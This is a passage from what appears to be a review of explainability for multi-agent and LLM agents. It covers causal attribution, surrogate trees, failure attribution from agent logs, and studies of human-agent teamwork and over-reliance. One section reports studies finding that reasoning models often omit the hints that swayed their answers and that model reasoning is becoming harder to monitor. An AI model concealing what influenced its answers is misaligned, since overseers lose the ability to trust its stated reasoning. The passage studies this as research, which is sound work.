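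The experiments don't show how well MACIE would explain trained neural networks. Weinberg's agents followed greedy rules with a set level of skill, and seven of the ten did worse than random actions would have. The causal model accounted for 62% to 78% of the variation in the data it was fitted to predict, so its predictions of what would have happened may be wrong. Where a simulator is available, a developer can avoid this error by rerunning the episode with the replacement.

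Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. In a separate test on the grid task, Weinberg gives the effects of replacing each agent as 4.20 and 5.80. The formula for interaction between two agents has the wrong sign. For the agents that earn 2 and 4 alone and 10 together, the effects of replacing them are 6 and 8, so the formula gives $10 - 6 - 8 = -4$. Weinberg interprets a negative result as interference, although these agents earn more by working together. A second measure, the Synergy Index, correctly gives 0.4 here, but it fails when returns are negative, as they are in the landmark task. If a team scores −10 and the agents' separate scores add up to −6, the index is about 0.67, which would count as strong cooperation.

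MACIE took an average of 0.79 seconds per task, but this is weak evidence of how fast it would be with larger teams. With two or three agents there are only four to eight possible groups, so an exact calculation would have needed fewer than the 12 to 15 samples Weinberg used. The running times for competing methods are estimates from other publications.

Maliha and Hougen's method, MAGIC-MASK, identifies important moments instead of important agents. It randomises an agent's actions at some steps, and a step counts as critical if the reward changes much. This can also miss duplicated work, because randomising one guard's action changes nothing while the other guard stays. The agents exchange lists of the situations they have tested, but only randomising both guards at once would reveal that the moment matters. MAGIC-MASK also runs while the agents are learning and influences which situations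 they explore, so the promise of an unchanged policy doesn't fully apply to it.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simple copy of a policy, such as a decision tree fitted to a network's choices. The best surrogate for explaining a policy may not be the best one to replace it. With one of Qian and colleagues' Lunar Lander experts, the tree agreed with the expert more often than logistic regression did, but logistic regression earned a much higher return than the tree, and a higher one than even the expert. That higher return is evidence that logistic regression behaves differently from the expert. A designer who wants a new policy should choose logistic regression. If the network will keep flying the lander, the tree describes it better, and the tree's own poor landings don't matter.

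A surrogate can also have high fidelity but explain very little. One of Qian and colleagues' experts for Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action at every step, so every surrogate matched it perfectly. If a car drives straight on in 95% of steps, the rule "always drive straight on" has a fidelity of 95% but explains none of the turns, which are probably what people want to know about. Fidelity figures are more informative when researchers report them separately for each action.

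Researchers should measure the same tree that people read. Qian and colleagues' diagrams show trees cut to a depth of three to make them readable, but the fidelity and return figures come from the full trees. Someone who relies on a diagram therefore doesn't know how often it matches the network.

ReShap also uses SHAP to divide the credit for each decision among the agent's inputs. Vertical speed had the most influence on all three Lunar Lander experts, which is plausible for a landing task. But this ranking doesn't show how fast the lander must fall before the agent fires its engine. Rudin makes a similar complaint about explanations that highlight the important parts of a picture. In her example, the highlighted areas are essentially the same for the label "Siberian husky" and the label "transverse flute".

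### Written reasoning and action logs

Many LLM agents write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer, so it is not always a reliable explanation. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

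Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently, but they aren't necessarily easier to check. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

The researchers could detect the unmentioned influence because they had put the hint there themselves and could compare the answers with and without it. A developer can test for any suspected influence in the same way by running the model again, but has to suspect it first. Suspecting it is harder in a team, where an agent may pass on a conclusion without mentioning the hint, and its teammates then build on that conclusion.

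An action log is a more reliable record of events, such as which agent called which tool, what the tool returned and which messages followed. Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Models to Systems* that explanations of LLM agents should cover these events as well as the model's decisions, and should show how the events affected the system's behaviour. Suppose one agent finds an old railway timetable and another uses it to book a train that no longer runs. An explanation of the booking agent's model might correctly show that it relied on the timetable, but the fault lies in the search result, which only an explanation of the whole system would include.

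The log shows that the search came before the booking, but not that it caused the mistake. The booking agent might have chosen a discontinued train anyway. To find out, a developer could put the current timetable into the log at that point and let the agents continue from there. Raza and colleagues propose a standard record for such investigations, the Minimal Explanation Packet, which would collect the main evidence from an agent's run in a form auditors can use.

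### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Reading a long log to find out what went wrong takes time, so researchers have tried to automate it. In failure attribution, a language model called a judge reads the log of a failed run and identifies the responsible agent and the step where that agent made the decisive mistake. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed.

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs that people have labelled in this way. Of these, 126 come from teams that the program CaptainAgent put together, and 58 come from Magentic-One, a team that people designed (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, 2026). In the original experiments, the best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the step was right in 14.2%.

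Later methods have improved on this. *AgenTracer* presents a model with 8 billion parameters, trained to trace failures, that beat the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%. But *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that every method it tested on Who&When was still much less accurate at identifying the responsible step than the responsible agent, including one that used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026.

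An almost correct answer can still help, since a developer who looks at step 21 will probably notice a mistake at step 20. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) and *DeFA* (2026) therefore also count answers within a few steps of the labelled one.

Some of the difficulty may come from incomplete logs. Who&When records what each agent produced, but not all the input it received. If a programmer agent edits the wrong file, a judge needs a record of whether the planner's instructions had reached the programmer. A newer benchmark, TraceElephant, includes the context each agent received at every step.

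A failure can also have several causes. Suppose a planner names the wrong file and a tester then approves the change without running any tests. Correcting either mistake might have saved the run, but a benchmark with one label per run would mark one of these answers wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) blames the low scores on this assumption of a single cause, not on a lack of ability in the models. That is probably part of the explanation. But accepting more answers makes it easier to be right by luck, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) lists a lenient scoring rule among the faults of another benchmark, Aegis.

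Researchers can avoid disputed labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* replayed the first part of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error, so the correct label was known. It produced 12,326 failed runs this way. However, an inserted error may look different from a natural one, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* found such differences in Who&When Pro. Judges trained on the benchmark's labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, but they had learned to look for the place where one agent's written reasoning stopped. Adding more reasoning after that place lowered the judges' accuracy by up to 99 points. High scores on inserted errors therefore don't show that a judge can find the cause of a real failure. *RecordRoute* (2026) uses natural failures, from TraceElephant and a benchmark called CatchBench, to test its own method for locating mistakes.

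A developer can check a judge's answer by correcting the suspected step and running the team again from there. Because language models don't always produce the same output, one successful rerun could be luck. Testing every step of a 50-step run ten times would take 500 partial reruns, so in practice the developer uses the judge's guess to choose which steps to test.

Explaining a black box afterwards preserves its performance, but it takes extra computation and the explanation may not match what the black box does. For example, explaining the seven neural networks that controlled traffic lights in Ingolstadt would not change the queue lengths. But computing exact Shapley values for them would require simulating 128 versions of the team, and the values would show how much each intersection contributed, not why any light changed. A decision tree fitted to each network could suggest reasons,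 but the city would have to measure how often the trees matched the networks.

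## Whether explanations improve trust and human-agent teamwork

When a person works with an agent, an explanation can affect the result even if it does not change the agent's policy. It may help the person predict the agent or catch its mistakes, but it may also distract them or lead them to accept a bad decision.

### Four outcomes

Studies of explanations measure four main outcomes, and an explanation that improves one doesn't always improve the others. *Understanding* is the ability to predict what an agent will do, or would do in a different situation. *Liking* includes a person's preference for an agent, comfort with it and stated trust in it. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the agent's decisions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. *Team performance* is the score the person and agent achieve together.

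An operator supervising train agents might dislike one because she correctly predicts that it will brake too late in snow. She might like another because it gives clear reasons, yet approve its mistakes as readily as its good decisions. She might also judge every decision correctly but spend so long reading explanations that the trains run late. A questionnaire about how helpful the explanations seem, like the one in the MIXRTs user study, would not measure most of this.

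### How a weaker agent can make a better team

Suppose a person and an agent have to go to different landmarks without discussing who goes where. The team scores $G$ if the person correctly anticipates the agent's choice and nothing otherwise. If the person anticipates it with probability $p$, the average score is $pG$. A neural network with $G = 10$ averages 6 if people anticipate its choice 60% of the time. A decision tree with $G = 8$ averages 7.2 if people anticipate its choice 90% of the time. The tree is a better teammate than this network as long as people anticipate the tree's choice more than 75% of the time.

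Something similar can happen when a person supervises the agent. Let $a$ be the share of the agent's decisions that are right, $f$ the share of right decisions that the person wrongly overrides, and $c$ the share of wrong decisions that the person corrects. The share of final decisions that are right is then

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)c$$

If a network is right 90% of the time, and its supervisor overrides 2% of its right decisions and corrects 10% of its wrong ones, the two together would be right 89.2% of the time. A decision tree that is right only 85% of the time would reach 92.3% with a supervisor who also overrides 2% of its right decisions but corrects 60% of its wrong ones.

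This is consistent with the rule that requiring interpretability can't raise the best achievable performance. If performance means the score of a team that includes a person, a tree that people work well with is one of the best policies available, so requiring interpretability doesn't lower the best achievable score. Testing the two agents without people would rank them in the wrong order.

The argument depends on people being able to predict or correct the agent. A readable policy is one way to achieve that, but a black box that behaves as people expect could be just as predictable.

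### Predicting what a policy will do

Silva and colleagues gave each of 15 participants three policies for cart pole: a decision tree, a small neural network and a decision list, which is a series of conditions read in order until one applies. For each policy, participants used it to predict the agent's action in five situations and then rated how interpretable and usable it was.

Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them, even though the researchers had simplified the network's weights and removed the nonlinear steps between its layers. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

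Fifteen people were enough to show this because each of them used all three policies and the differences were large. The statistic used to compare completion times measures how consistently the policies rank from fastest to slowest across people. Its value was 26. The maximum for 15 people and three policies is 30, which would mean that the order was the same for everyone.

A sample this small can't reliably detect a modest difference between trees and lists, or show whether programmers benefit more than other people. Silva and colleagues also compared the policies by ratings and time, not by the share of correct predictions, and a quick answer may be wrong. No one played alongside the agents. The list that participants found easy to use performed worse than the tree, with an average return of 414.4 compared with 499.5.

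*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested understanding with questions that had right answers. Its 48 participants each watched a person and a simulated robot work together in the building game Minecraft, for about ten minutes under each of three conditions. The robot gave no explanation in one condition, the screen showed a short phrase describing its current decision in another, and the screen showed its decision trees with the active path highlighted in the third. The researchers interrupted every two minutes to ask about the current situation, how the robot was deciding and what it would do next.

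Neither explanation improved answers about the current situation, which participants could already see on the screen. Both improved answers about how the robot was deciding. Only the tree significantly improved answers to the prediction questions, which included what the robot would do if its inputs changed. This is to be expected, because the phrase gives only the endpoint the tree has reached, while the tree also shows what would lead to other actions.

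### The cost of reading an explanation

In a second experiment, Paleja and colleagues had 30 people play with the robot to build a four-level house from 89 objects as quickly as possible. The robot could collect materials and craft some items, but only the person could build. The robot used the same program every time and only the explanation changed, though participants believed they were playing with three different robots. Differences in building time therefore can't be due to differences in the robot's policy.

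The researchers divided participants by how quickly they had built the house alone. The 13 slower builders, whom the paper calls novices, finished faster with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the trees, although the trees had produced the best predictions in the first experiment. The 17 experts took longer with explanations than without them, and longer still when the display included the tree that the robot used to infer what the person was doing.

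Paleja and colleagues think that experts already knew roughly what to expect from a cooperative robot, so the explanation taught them little and distracted them from building. This is plausible, though they didn't test understanding during these games. The groups are also small, and the researchers separated them after noticing two clusters in the building times.

Participants still rated the robot with the trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without an explanation. A designer who relied on these ratings would show everyone the trees, even though teams would finish the house faster if novices got the phrase and experts got no explanation.

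### Predictable partners in Hanabi

Experiments with the cooperative card game Hanabi vary the agent instead of the explanation. In the two-player version, the players build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Completing all five piles gives a perfect score of 25. The players can see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or uses a hint to identify all of the partner's cards of one colour or number. Hints are limited, so players try to convey more than a hint literally says, which works only if the partner interprets the hint as intended.

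An agent that learns by playing with copies of itself can develop conventions that nobody else understands. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected published scores, three of which show how much this can matter:

| Agent | How it chooses | Average score with a copy of itself | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
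| Intentional AI | Written rules | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| SAD+AUX | Neural network | 24.0 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | Neural network | 24.1 | 15.8 |

SAD+AUX scored almost twice as much as Intentional AI when each played with a copy of itself, but about six points less when each played with people. We would expect this kind of reversal if the argument is right. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the scores with people come from different experiments, and the experiment with the learned agents used only two arrangements of the deck. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes Intentional AI as using an explicit model of the human player and conventions that people follow. Pairs of people on an online Hanabi site average 17 points.

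Other-Play, whose training discouraged private conventions, is also a black box, yet it scored highest with people. Most of SAD+AUX's problem therefore seems to have come from how it learned to communicate, and changing the training reduced the problem without making the policy readable.

Siu and colleagues then compared Other-Play with SmartBot, which had the best score of any rule-based agent when playing with a copy of itself (23.0). Each of the 29 participants played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. The scores didn't differ significantly ($p = 0.709$), but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They also trusted it more, said they understood it better and thought it was the better player.

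Some people preferred SmartBot even though they scored much lower with it. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed.

Experienced players were the most negative about Other-Play, while less experienced players rated the two agents about equally. One participant complained about Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Siu and colleagues note that some versions of Other-Play use a hint about colour to tell the partner to discard their fifth card, which a person would need many games to discover. Experts probably notice such broken conventions more than beginners do.

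Chen and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people trust learned agents less even when those agents perform better, which describes the three participants above but not the average result. The experiment also doesn't show that the more predictable agent produced better teams, though with 29 people it could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Participants never saw SmartBot's rules, so they preferred it for its behaviour, not because they could read its policy.

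A larger experiment with 241 participants also found that people's preferences depended only weakly on the team's score. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents, including SmartBot, Other-Play and one that moved at random. Better predictors of preference included the variety of an agent's actions, its scores with other kinds of agent and how it handled obvious choices, such as whether to play a card it knew was playable. With only eight agents, it is hard to separate the effects of so many measures. But all these measures can be calculated without people, and Siu and colleagues hope that developers can eventually use them as rewards in training. That could be another way to make black boxes better partners without making them interpretable.

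Researchers are also trying to measure people's impressions of teamwork more consistently. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops two questionnaires for this, using data from 409 participants. In one of its three studies, 94 people played Hanabi with a rule-based agent, a learned agent and another person. Ratings of the human partner are a useful baseline, since a low rating for an agent means less if people rate one another just as low.

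### Reading a teammate's policy and changing it

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) compared readable and black-box agents in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players cook and deliver soups. In one kitchen, a barrier forces the players to pass items to each other. In the other, they can work separately, but soups that combine ingredients from both sides earn more.

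The readable agents were small decision trees, with only two and three endpoints after the researchers removed redundant branches. When each agent played with the simulated partner it had trained with, the trees averaged 315.2 in the first kitchen and 171.5 in the second, while neural networks averaged 403.2 and 295.0. The trees scored 22% and 42% lower, respectively.

The researchers then divided 50 people into five groups of ten. Each person played four rounds in each kitchen with one of the following teammates:

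- a tree that the person could see and edit between rounds
- a tree that the person could see and that retrained itself on their play between rounds
- a fixed tree that the person could see
- the same fixed tree, hidden from the person
- a fixed neural network

Showing people the fixed tree produced no measurable improvement over hiding it. A tree with two or three endpoints may be so simple that people can work out its behaviour by playing alongside it. Showing the tree also doesn't give it abilities it lacks.

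Editing was more useful. In the second kitchen, people who could edit their tree scored significantly higher than those with a fixed tree, and the network's group did not score significantly higher than the people who could edit. In the first kitchen, the network did significantly better than every version of the tree, although several people who edited their trees beat the network group's best score in the last two rounds. Each group had ten people, so a difference that isn't significant could still be large.

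People already familiar with decision trees improved more over the four rounds in the second kitchen. Participants' opinions of the editing tool ranged from good to poor. An editable policy may therefore help an engineer much more than it helps an operator who has never used a decision tree.

The argument for editing an agent is that a fixed one may not adapt to a sensible partner. In a demonstration in another kitchen, a person placed ingredients on a counter for a publicly available learned agent to pick up, but the agent stood still for about 80% of the remaining time and the team scored nothing. When the person instead copied the agent's habit of fetching its own ingredients, the team scored 40.

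Paleja and colleagues conclude that black boxes currently make better teammates in this game because they are easier to train. In the second kitchen, however, two agents following a simple hand-written strategy for sharing ingredients scored 408, well above both the tree and the network, so a good policy there doesn't have to be complicated. Much of the tree's low score must therefore come from training that didn't find good cooperative behaviour, and the network's training didn't find it either.

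### Accepting wrong advice

A team's game score doesn't show whether people relied on the agent at the right moments. Experiments in which an agent makes separate recommendations can measure this, because researchers know which recommendations are wrong.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that earlier studies reporting better decisions with explanations had used an AI that was more accurate than the people it advised. In one study on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0% and the two together 74.6%. Under these conditions, letting the AI decide alone would be most accurate, and anything that makes people agree with it more often will tend to improve their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognise its mistakes.

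Bansal and colleagues therefore selected questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. All the teams did better than either the person or the AI alone. But teams given explanations didn't do significantly better than teams shown only how confident the AI was. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

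An invented example shows how these effects can cancel out. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of questions with two possible answers. Without an explanation, people reject 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so the team is right $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 84\%$ of the time. With an explanation, they reject 5% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so the team is still right $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 84\%$ of the time. The explanation makes people more trusting but no better at telling good advice from bad. The team accepts a wrong answer on 12% of questions instead of 8%, and rejects a right one on 4% instead of 8%. The team would therefore be worse off with the explanation if accepting a wrong answer did more harm than rejecting a right one.

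The researchers also tried explaining the alternative answer whenever the AI wasn't confident. In a pilot study, showing the arguments for both answers had made people less likely to accept wrong recommendations. In the main experiment, the adaptive version seemed to move people's agreement with the AI in the right direction but didn't significantly improve accuracy.

Earlier researchers had reduced over-reliance on AI by forcing people to engage with explanations, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports a reduction without such measures. It argues that whether explanations help depends on how much effort it takes to do the task and to check the explanation.

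The two findings are compatible. To check a highlighted phrase in a review, a person still has to read the rest of the review, so the highlight saves little effort and may only look convincing. But if a train agent reports that it stopped because a particular signal is red, the operator can look at the signal and reject the decision if the signal is green, without planning the train's route herself.

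Explanations from LLM agents may often take a lot of effort to check. If a team of agents recommends cancelling a train and supplies several pages of discussion, the operator may need longer to verify the discussion than to make the decision herself. She may then accept the recommendation because the text sounds competent. This is a prediction from the effort-based account, since none of the experiments above tested such a team. A researcher could test it by planting errors in the agents' recommendations and counting how many the operator catches with and without the discussion.

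## Ways of balancing interpretability and performance

Designers who want people to understand their agents have to decide how much performance to give up for it. Some methods let them control this trade-off while they train or simplify a policy. Others aim to reduce the loss by using readable rules for only some decisions, building policies from concepts people already know, or letting people repair the policies they read.

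### Limiting the size of a tree

Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, grow a decision tree during training and add a test only when it promises a large enough gain in return. The tree starts as a single endpoint, which stores an estimate of the return from each action. As the agent acts, the program also keeps track of tests that could replace the endpoint, and estimates how good each action would be on either side of them. The value of a possible test is

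$$v\,(v_L \Delta_L + v_R \Delta_R)$$

Here $v$ is how often the agent reaches this part of the tree, $v_L$ and $v_R$ are the shares of those visits that would fall on each side of the test, and $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_R$ are the improvements over the current action on each side. Suppose the agent reaches it in 20% of steps and the test would split these visits equally. If a better action adds 4 to the return on one side and nothing changes on the other, the test is worth $0.2 \times (0.5 \times 4) = 0.4$.

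The program adds the test if its value exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it lowers the threshold by 0.01% and continues. After adding a test, it resets the threshold to its starting level.

The researchers tried this on a task in which a robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and compared it with an older method for growing trees. They ran each version ten times:

| Method | Average number of nodes | Average reward |
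|---|---|---|
| Older method | 194.2 | −75.73 |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for reward | 20.2 | −18.59 |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for size | 7 | −27.20 |

The seven-node trees scored worse on average than the 20-node trees, mostly because one of their ten runs failed. The other nine runs averaged −18.8, so a tree with three tests was usually enough.

However, the threshold doesn't simply set how much a test must be worth to be added. The seven-node trees started from a threshold of 10 million, which takes about 161,000 steps to fall to 1. If useful tests in this task are worth about 1, a 500,000-step training run has time to add only three. This would explain why all ten trees had exactly seven nodes, and why the reward collapsed when the researchers raised the threshold much higher. In effect, they were choosing the number of tests. They also didn't compare the trees with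 a neural network, so the experiment doesn't show how much reward the robot lost by using a tree.

A designer can also start with a large tree and cut it back. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* compares three ways of doing this, starting with trees of up to 1,024 endpoints fitted to neural networks. The most successful one counts how often the agent reaches each node, removes a batch of the least visited ones and runs the policy again. If the reward falls too far, the program restores the batch and tries smaller ones. It also merges neighbouring endpoints that have the same action, which simplifies the tree without changing what the agent does. These are some of the results for a version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine power:

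| Endpoints | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 33 | 194.1 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 63.9% |

Removing 97% of the endpoints lowered the reward by about 30 points. But the reward didn't fall steadily, and the tree with 32 endpoints did far better than the one with 116. The standard deviations range from 91 to 164 points, so some of the differences between similar trees are probably due to chance. A designer who picks the tree with 32 endpoints because it scored highest should test it again on new episodes, since its high score may also be due to chance.

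Average reward is also a poor measure of how well a tree handles rare emergencies. Suppose a branch prevents a crash that would otherwise happen in one in 10,000 episodes. A test of 100 episodes has a 99% chance of not including one of these episodes, so the program would probably remove the branch.

### Letting people choose between a rule and a black box

A system can use an interpretable model for some decisions and a black box for others. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) pairs a black-box classifier with a short list of rules. The first rule that fits a case gives a prediction, which the user can accept or replace with the black box's prediction. The rules are in order of decreasing accuracy, so a user who wants more interpretable predictions accepts those from rules further down the list.

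One of their lists predicts delinquency from a survey of children's experiences:

| Rule | Share of cases | Accuracy of the rule | Accuracy of the black box on these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Second | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| Third | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% |
| Fourth | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% |

A user can get a readable prediction in 84% of cases with no loss of accuracy. Using all four rules lowers overall accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and almost half of that loss comes from the fourth rule, which covers very few cases. Reading the list also reveals a likely error. The first rule applies only to children who say somebody has attacked them with a weapon, which is hardly plausible for 84% of children, so the answers may be coded the wrong way round.

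Pan and colleagues plot this choice as a transparency-accuracy curve, with the share of cases that the rules decide on the horizontal axis and the combined accuracy of the rules and the black box on the vertical axis. For the list above, accuracy stays flat until the rules decide 84% of cases, then falls. Because designers don't know how much transparency each user will want, the training program maximises the area under the curve, minus a penalty for each rule. On most of the eight data sets tested, this gave a better curve than adding a black box to a separately trained rule list.

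The researchers also asked 154 people, mostly students of computer science and business, to choose between rules and black boxes. For each prediction, participants saw both options with their estimated accuracy. About 80% chose the rule when its accuracy was up to 4% lower in relative terms, such as 86.4% instead of 90%. When the rule was 5% less accurate, about another fifth switched to the black box. But at least 30% still preferred the rule when it was 25% less accurate.

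Participants made these choices in a survey, where a wrong prediction had no consequences for them. The study also measured how much people want a readable rule, not whether they understand it or make better decisions with it. Still, their answers varied widely, which is a good reason not to set the same trade-off between interpretability and performance for everyone.

Sharing control in this way is harder for agents, because a rule that is accurate in the situations a network's actions lead to may do badly in those its own actions lead to, as in behaviour cloning. People also can't choose a model every few seconds, so the designer would have to decide in advance when the rules apply, which removes much of the flexibility Pan and colleagues wanted. LLM agents that exchange hybrid messages use a fixed division of this kind, sending the conclusion as text and the rest as hidden states.

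### Policies that use named concepts

A neural network can also include a stage that people can read. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of simulated robots to defend a goal in a game of tag. Each defender's network first estimates concepts chosen by an expert, such as whether an attacker is close enough to tag, which attacker to pursue, where the attackers are and whether they are coming from the left or the right. In the "hard" version, the rest of the network receives only these concepts. The "soft" version has fewer named concepts but also passes on other, unnamed numbers.

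During training, a program supplies the correct value of each concept, and the network is penalised for wrong estimates as well as rewarded for good play. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes the same approach with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda L_{\text{concepts}}$$

Training minimises $L$. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, errors in estimating the concepts barely affect $L$, so the estimates may be inaccurate and the concepts' names may mislead a reader. If $\lambda$ is very large, the network may estimate the concepts well but play badly.

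The defenders won these shares of games in simulation:

| Robots on each team | No concepts | Soft version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 51% | 83% |
| 3 | 16% | 55% | 74% |
| 5 | 31% | 32% | 78% |

The most interpretable version won most often, but an expert had specified which concepts it should use, and the ordinary network had no such help. The ordinary network learned a poor strategy of driving in circles and constantly trying to tag. Performance also depended heavily on the choice of concepts. Without the attackers' positions and relative directions, the hard version's win rate with two robots fell from 83% to 23%.

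A test with real robots shows how named concepts can help engineers find a fault. The hard version won only 25% of 20 games, compared with 35% for the ordinary network. When a program replaced wrong concept values with correct ones, its win rate rose to 95%. This meant that the part of the network that chose the actions worked, and the fault was in how the robots interpreted their surroundings. Correcting only the positions and directions raised the win rate to 80%. A person couldn't make such corrections at every step, but an engineer could use the result to decide which part of the network to retrain. Corrections didn't help the soft version.

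When Zabounidis and colleagues deliberately changed a concept to indicate that an attacker was within range, the robot became much more likely to try to tag it, so the concept influenced its actions as the name suggests. The stages before and after the concepts are still black boxes. A person can see that the policy has estimated that an attacker is approaching from the left, but can't follow how it reached that estimate or weighed it against the others.

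### Concepts without names

Experts may not know which concepts a task requires, so in *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) have the network learn them. Their method, ELV, gives each agent a fixed number of concepts. For each one, the network calculates the probability that it is present and a list of numbers that describes it. Training encourages the concepts to retain enough information to reconstruct the agent's observation and, when combined across the team, the full state. ELV weights the concepts by importance and uses them to score the agent's actions.

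ELV combined with QMIX's mixer did better than ordinary QMIX on difficult StarCraft battles and won more than 90% of the time in one of the hardest. Part of this advantage may come from extra information. As Sun and colleagues describe the method, the weights depend on the whole team's concepts, so unlike QMIX's agents, ELV's agents need one another's concepts while they act.

The number of concepts also involves a trade-off. Sun and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 24. Eight were too few for one of the most difficult battles. Using 24 gave better results in complex battles but made little difference in small ones, and a person would have three times as many concepts to learn as with 8.

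These concepts probably don't mean much to a person. Sun and colleagues plotted them on a two-dimensional map, where they formed separate clusters, and measured which parts of the observation each concept helped to reconstruct. They then matched each part with one concept. In one run, "Concept 9" corresponded to a particular enemy unit. But this procedure matches every part of the observation with a concept even if the concepts mix several parts. This match also doesn't show what the concept records about the enemy, which could be its health, its distance or whether it is a good target.

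In a better test, researchers would show people when a concept was active in several episodes and ask them to predict when it would be active in new ones. They would then change the concept and ask what the agent would do. If participants can't answer these questions, a policy with 24 unnamed concepts is hardly more interpretable to them than any other neural network.

### Repairing a policy by hand

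A person who understands a policy may also be able to correct it without retraining it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that turns trees into short Python programs for this purpose.

In the game Seaquest, for example, the player controls a submarine and should rescue divers. The game gives points for shooting enemies but not for each diver rescued, so the trained agents didn't bring the divers they had collected to the surface. Because the reward caused this fault, it couldn't have been detected from the training reward. Adding one line at the start of the agent's program, which moves the submarine up whenever the program registers a diver, increased the share of cases in which the agent rescued at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%.

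In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The two heights have a correlation of 99.9%, so the mistake did no harm in ordinary games, but it lowered the agent's performance in a version where the opponent stops moving after hitting the ball. Replacing one variable prevented this drop without making the agent worse at the original game.

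These repairs were possible because the programs were short and their inputs had clear meanings. The same method failed to produce good policies for two simulated walking and hopping robots. The researchers also asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate policies for Pong, and the practitioners rated the tree programs the most interpretable. But the participants didn't have to find or correct a fault, and people without programming experience might do much worse.

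Editing one agent can also put its teammates in situations that did not occur during their training, so even a small edit calls for retesting the whole team.

### A worked choice for seven junctions

Suppose a city wants agents to control the lights at seven junctions on a main road, like the one in Ingolstadt that Chen and colleagues simulated. It should first work out who needs explanations and what they will use them for:

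| Person | Question | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Why is this light still red, and should I override it? | The test that decided it, readable in seconds |
| Traffic engineer | Which junction is causing the queue? | Every policy, plus simulations that change one junction at a time |
| Accident investigator | What did each agent observe and do? | A complete log |
| Resident | Why does my street wait so long? | Waiting times and the rule that leads to them |

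The city may also have legal duties. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI safety components for managing road traffic. Providers must supply clear instructions and make such systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This doesn't necessarily require an interpretable model. These duties apply from 2 December 2027, after an amendment reported in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

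The city must next decide which agents need readable policies. The investigator can use a log no matter which model controls the lights. If operators override only the two junctions beside a hospital, the city could use decision trees there and neural networks at the other five. But an engineer tracing a queue along the road would then be unable to read the policies at those five. The city should test both this mixture and an all-tree team.

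A fair comparison needs the best neural networks that the available resources allow, because any decision tree would look good next to weak ones. It also needs several interpretable candidates, including a hand-written rule such as MaxPressure, which gives the green light to the traffic with the largest difference between the queues before and after the junction.

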